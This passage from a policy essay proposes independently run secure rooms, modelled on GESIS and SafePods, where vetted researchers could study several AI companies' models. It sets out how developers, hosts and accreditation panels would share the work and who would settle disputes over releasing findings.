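An independent host, such as a university or a consortium, would have less reason to protect a company's sales or a minister's reputation. Its room could have terminals connected to several AI companies, so a team could run the same experiment on competing models. GESIS's safe rooms similarly give access to several countries' data. The host would need no model weights and relatively little computing power of its own, but it couldn't make any company connect.

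Several organisations can share the work of providing on-site access, as a university, a data provider and an accreditation panel already do for SafePods. For AI models, the best division is probably for the developer to keep the weights and the computing, for independent bodies to run the room and choose the researchers, and for the law to require the developer to take part. The developer could object to a release within a fixed number of days, but someone else cleared to see the evidence would decide whether the developer was protecting a secret or its reputation.

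The British system gives data owners the right to refuse even a good project. AI companies shouldn't have that right, because they could use it to reject the interpretability team's proposal.
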